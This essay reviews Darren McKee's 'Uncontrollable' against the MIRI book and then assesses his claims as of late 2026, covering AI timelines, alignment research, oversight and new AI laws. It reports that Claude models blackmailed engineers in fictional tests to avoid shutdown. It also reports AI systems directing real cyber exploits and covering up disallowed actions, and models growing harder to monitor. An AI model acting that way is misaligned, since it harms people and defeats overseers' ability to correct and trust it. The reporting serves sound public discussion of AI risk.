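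In *Darren McKee's Shortform*, McKee rejected the guess and thought that making a book 20 percent longer would hardly change its readership. If so, the longer book is easily the better choice, but nobody had any data. Another commenter, who had worked on the book's website, thought that most buyers wouldn't finish the book anyway and that many people would read at least some of the free material online.

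McKee also disliked the MIRI book's style. Many of its chapters open with parables, some of them about aliens, and it relies on evolution, which he says most people don't really understand. In *Uncontrollable* he had used cookies, pizza, a messy room, a smartphone and food poisoning because almost everyone has experience with them. A commenter who explains AI safety to varied audiences for a living agreed that the MIRI book wouldn't get through to the general public. Another commenter enjoyed all the parables and found the leaded gasoline story, which McKee had singled out for praise, one of the most boring parts. Professionals also disagreed about the style. Transformer's *Book Review* called the MIRI book "such a chore to read", while Shlegeris really liked the writing.

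McKee is probably right that more people can follow a chapter that starts with pizza. But pizza explains only the easy part, that people want different things. It is harder to explain why an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something else entirely, and nothing in an ordinary kitchen illustrates that. Evolution offers a parallel. People evolved a taste for sugar because sugar kept them alive, and then they invented artificial sweeteners. McKee liked that example when he read it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An introduction that explained it to beginners as patiently as McKee explains his cookie example might be better than either book.

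### Safe innovation or a halt

The two books differ most on what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, with countries prepared to bomb data centers that violate it. They would also ban the publication of AI research and forbid anyone outside a monitoring regime to own more than eight GPUs. Companies use tens of thousands of these chips to train leading models. McKee tried to keep an open mind about the eight-GPU limit but still found it almost laughable. He was baffled that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't explained how such a ban could pass or survive the damage it might do to the economy. He would rather argue for safe AI innovation through five or ten more palatable measures that bring in allies. He thinks his approach is more likely to succeed, though he calls both unlikely.

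McKee's objection is fair as far as politics goes, but a policy can be easy to pass and still not work. If ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, licenses and audits that let companies keep building it will fail regardless of political support. If the danger is much smaller, a halt gives up enormous benefits. A commenter made roughly this point to McKee, asking whether Yudkowsky and Soares's choices would make more sense to him if he were as sure as they are. The disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which his review barely discusses.

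Shlegeris argues in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the MIRI authors slide from "ASI built with today's techniques would kill everyone" to "ASI will kill everyone", and hardly mention that the world may look very different by the time ASI arrives. People may have lived with powerful AIs for years by then, and researchers will have seen many of them misbehave. Shlegeris expects that period to offer many chances to reduce the risk, so he finds "relatively incremental interventions" much more promising than a halt. His policy views were therefore closer to those in *Uncontrollable*, which he hadn't read, than to those in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he was recommending.

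Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, replied that alignment is still at the stage of alchemy. As Scher understood it, Shlegeris hoped that AI assistants would take the field from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Having thought about it, Scher considered this "only moderately crazy", but still a good reason for a moratorium.

McCluskey offered a different comparison in Bayesian Investor's *IABIED* (2025), his review of the MIRI book for readers who already know the debate. He compared alignment to training an army that won't stage a coup. In his view, tests give moderately promising evidence that the soldiers will obey, but it is hard to know whether they will still obey in situations the tests didn't cover. If he's right, researchers can make progress step by step, which suits McKee's approach. However, the comparison is less reassuring because nobody can test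 the army on an actual coup. McCluskey also doubted that governments could enforce a shutdown for the decades that MIRI's kind of research would need.

### The people who had read both

William Kiely, the reader who had pointed McCluskey to *Uncontrollable*, had made it his top recommendation on AI about ten months earlier, ahead of the books by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Brian Christian. He had given the MIRI book a 75 percent chance of overtaking it. After listening to the MIRI book as an audiobook, he wrote under Shlegeris's post that he didn't think it had, though he wanted to reread it in print before deciding.

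Kiely was already a fan of McKee's book, but he had expected to change his mind and didn't, so his opinion carries more weight than a fan's usually would. It is still one person's view after one listen, and he thought someone could write a much better introduction than either book. McKee had asked for someone other than himself to write a detailed comparison, and had offered a free copy to whoever needed it. Kiely offered to produce one within a week or two, but neither he nor anyone else seems to have published one.

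The best substitute is to compare McCluskey's reviews of the two books. He accuses both of overconfidence. McKee's definition of *superintelligence* is too weak to support his conclusion, and McCluskey says Yudkowsky and Soares write as if "smarter than any human" and "smarter than humanity collectively" were interchangeable.

The books fail in opposite ways on the risk of extinction. McCluskey quotes a distinction from William MacAskill, who had endorsed McKee's book, between an AI that doesn't always try to do what its developer intended and one that tries hard to disempower all of humanity. McKee explains the first kind to beginners but never quite makes the case for the second. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the second, but McCluskey complains that they want readers to be certain that even slight misalignment will be fatal. Lawfare also judged their thesis unproven, partly because nobody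 has settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says that most researchers who fear an AI takeover are much less convinced than MIRI that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat everyone.

McKee's book is probably better for a newcomer who wants to know why experts are worried about AI. Someone who already knows about those worries and wants the argument that AI threatens human extinction needs to read the MIRI book and a few of its critics.

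### Why so few people had read it

Some commenters thought the choice of which book to promote shouldn't depend on quality. One argued that people should rally around the MIRI book even if others were moderately better, because it was the obvious choice for people who hadn't agreed on one beforehand. It had a famous name behind it and a launch visible to the general public. McKee answered that recommending a second book alongside it takes very little effort. That's true of a reading list, and AISafety.info lists both books, but it's less true of a television interview.

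A MIRI employee said more bluntly that McKee's book did not appear to have worked, and that the world was about to find out whether MIRI's would. The employee hadn't read McKee's book and said the reasons might have nothing to do with its quality. McKee agreed that its reach had been limited, and blamed his lack of fame and backing.

McKee's explanation fits the facts well. The publisher advertises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an instant New York Times bestseller and one of The New Yorker's best books of 2025. Many of its first-week reviewers were still arguing about its merits, so its quality can't have been what got it noticed. McKee reckoned that AI safety supporters and the institutional push could account for much of its first 6,000 to 8,000 sales, and he'd had no comparable push. Lawfare mentioned *Uncontrollable* in passing as a forerunner of the MIRI book, alongside books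 by Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Russell.

McKee may also have made things harder for himself by warning forum members in his launch post that the book held little new for them. The warning was honest, but it gave the people who would later choose which book to recommend a good reason not to read his.

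## How the book's claims stand at the end of 2026

Peter McCluskey found nothing clearly out of date in *Uncontrollable* when he reviewed it on Bayesian Investor in January 2025. AI has changed a great deal since then, and measurements are now available for claims that McKee could support only with expert opinion in 2023. They mostly support his claims about how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to align, but have much less bearing on extinction.

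### When superintelligence might arrive

McKee's ten-year forecast for ASI, counted from 2023, runs to about 2033, and his looser forecast runs to 2053. The looser forecast uses his expert-level definition of ASI. He should be judged by that definition because his other one is too vague to test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The best public models managed about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts them at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's measure involves no definition of ASI and covers mostly software, but on the tasks it covers, McKee was right that progress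 is exponential.

The trend is more robust than the individual numbers. On LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still shift any model's result by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve, but today's models are well past that range.

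A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble most work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. These models are therefore not yet at expert level in every intellectual task.

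The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), says he thinks the forecasts built on METR's chart are badly wrong. He extrapolated the chart to September 2026 and got 26.7 hours for the most capable models. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate from work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models, the gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times, which is still very large. Real research tasks are often vague, and some may be impossible for anyone, so failing at them is a less clear sign of weakness than failing a test with a known answer, though McKee's definition of ASI covers vague tasks too.

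The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts something close to McKee's ASI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is about as demanding as McKee's, since AI must beat the top experts but is allowed a few exceptions. They also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. This milestone covers only AI research, so it could arrive well before McKee's ASI.

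Lifland and colleagues' main reason for the new dates was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. Several simpler extrapolations they tried gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but some of those also start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures.

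Outsiders can't check the most important estimate here, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecast moved this far in three months because of one report, so it could move back.

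In his 2025 review, McCluskey noted that AI companies sounded increasingly confident of having ASI within five years, and wondered whether they knew more than other experts or were just optimists. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and wants companies to pause, but its forecasters, like the companies' staff, chose to work on AI partly because they expected it to be important soon.

McKee's ten-year forecast is well supported but not confirmed, because no AI meets his definition. The main debate now is whether ten years was too long. The thirty-year end of the range looks much less plausible than it did in 2023, though Naam's figures are a good reason not to rule it out.

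### Whether good behavior carries over

McKee's surgery example is badly outdated, but his broader doubt about alignment still holds, because models don't reliably follow instructions even when they understand them. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and never gave in. The model's rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such transcripts.

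They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Training on close copies of the test had suppressed bad behavior in the test but had not reduced it on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call that risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

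These results support McKee's claim that a list of approved and forbidden acts isn't enough. They are also more encouraging than his chapter on Asimov's laws, because a model taught why some acts are better than others also behaved better in situations quite unlike its training. However, the method was sensitive to details. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). When the researchers left out that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

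By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had mostly experimented on older models in made-up situations, while Lindsey also described real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions.

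None of this has caused a catastrophe. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's alignment work. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, they become less safe as they improve, and METR's other work suggests that they are improving fast.

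Better evidence than McKee had now supports his claim that alignment is unsolved, but it doesn't fill the gap that McCluskey found between misalignment and extinction. A model that blackmails an engineer in a story, or hacks a real computer, is misaligned, but people can still switch it off and retrain it.

### Whether people can stay in control

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder for people to oversee. McKee's claim is about much more capable systems, so the finding supports it only as a trend. Oversight could improve again, because Lindsey's team is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

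The blackmail tests also provide an example of an AI acting to avoid being shut down, which McKee's smartphone comparison lacked. He could now give beginners this example instead of one from science fiction, although the test scenarios were fictional and researchers had designed them to make blackmail tempting. Nobody has yet tried to control a system that meets McKee's definition of ASI, so the book's title is still an untested prediction.

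### What governments have done with his proposals

In 2023 nearly everything on McKee's policy list was still a proposal in the United States, but some of it is now law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The federal government has no equivalent statute, but under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

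| McKee's proposal | Closest match in these measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and audits | Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers; the accord's signatories hire auditors by December 31, 2026 | Illinois's audits start in 2028; the accord is voluntary |
| Transparency | California and New York require published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, within 15 days and 72 hours | Developers write their own frameworks |
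| Liability for harm | New York fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation | The fine is for breaking the Act, and doesn't compensate victims |
| Labels on AI content | None | |
| Public money for safety research | Nothing near the scale of a moonshot | |
| International agreement | None | |

The proposals that cost companies least have made the most progress. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue. McKee also wanted companies to have to obtain a license before training a model, but none of the four measures requires this. McCluskey complained that the book's policies would make people think only slightly more carefully, a criticism that applies more to these laws than to the book.

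McKee was partly wrong about how quickly societies respond. He argued that they often need ten or twenty years to organize against a threat, but California had a law in force a little over two years after his book appeared. The laws may still come too late. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there is a substantial chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before Illinois's first mandatory audit. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which goes well beyond anything governments have adopted.

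The record since 2023 supports McKee's judgment that moderate rules can pass. His more important claim, that such rules can make continued AI development safe, is untested. Auditors would have to detect misalignment, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

### Whether he was alarmist

McKee's worry is far more widely shared now than when a Goodreads reviewer called his tone polarizing. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The following month, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was developing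 too slowly.

People inside the AI companies have also become blunter. In September the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger said the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade was more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best.

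Hubinger's number is similar to McKee's, but his claim is much bolder. He was talking about everyone dying within ten years, whereas McKee's 10 percent probably comes from survey questions that had no deadline and covered more than extinction. Hubinger also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, so he knew about the encouraging alignment results and was still this worried.

That should make a skeptic take the danger more seriously, but it isn't strong evidence for the number. Staff at AI companies know things outsiders don't about how capable the models are and how training goes wrong. But the risk of extinction depends on the goals of a far more capable AI and whether anyone could stop it, and the staff haven't seen such an AI either. Many safety researchers also chose their jobs because they were already worried. This applies less to Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model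 acquires most of its general ability.

The polls add even less evidence. Most respondents learned about the danger from the experts and executives McKee cites, so treating their concern as further evidence would count those warnings twice. Someone can also be "somewhat concerned" about a risk of 1 percent. Public worry does answer the complaint that McKee's view is too extreme for ordinary readers. But it doesn't show whether he exaggerates the danger, and his claim that AI could cause extinction is as untested as it was in 2023.

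### What a new edition would have to change

McKee doesn't appear to have published a new edition or a revised forecast. He still gives interviews about the book, including one on the SGEM podcast in 2026.

The argument for acting under uncertainty needs little revision. The timeline chapter needs new evidence more than new dates, since METR's measurements are better than the surveys and forecasting sites McKee had to use. The policy section is the most dated. It advises readers to press their representatives for audits and transparency, but they should now know which laws already require these and what those laws leave out. The list of resources has also aged. McKee sends readers to 80,000 Hours for AI safety career advice, but McCluskey pointed out that its reliability had become controversial after a dispute over whether it should advertise jobs at OpenAI.
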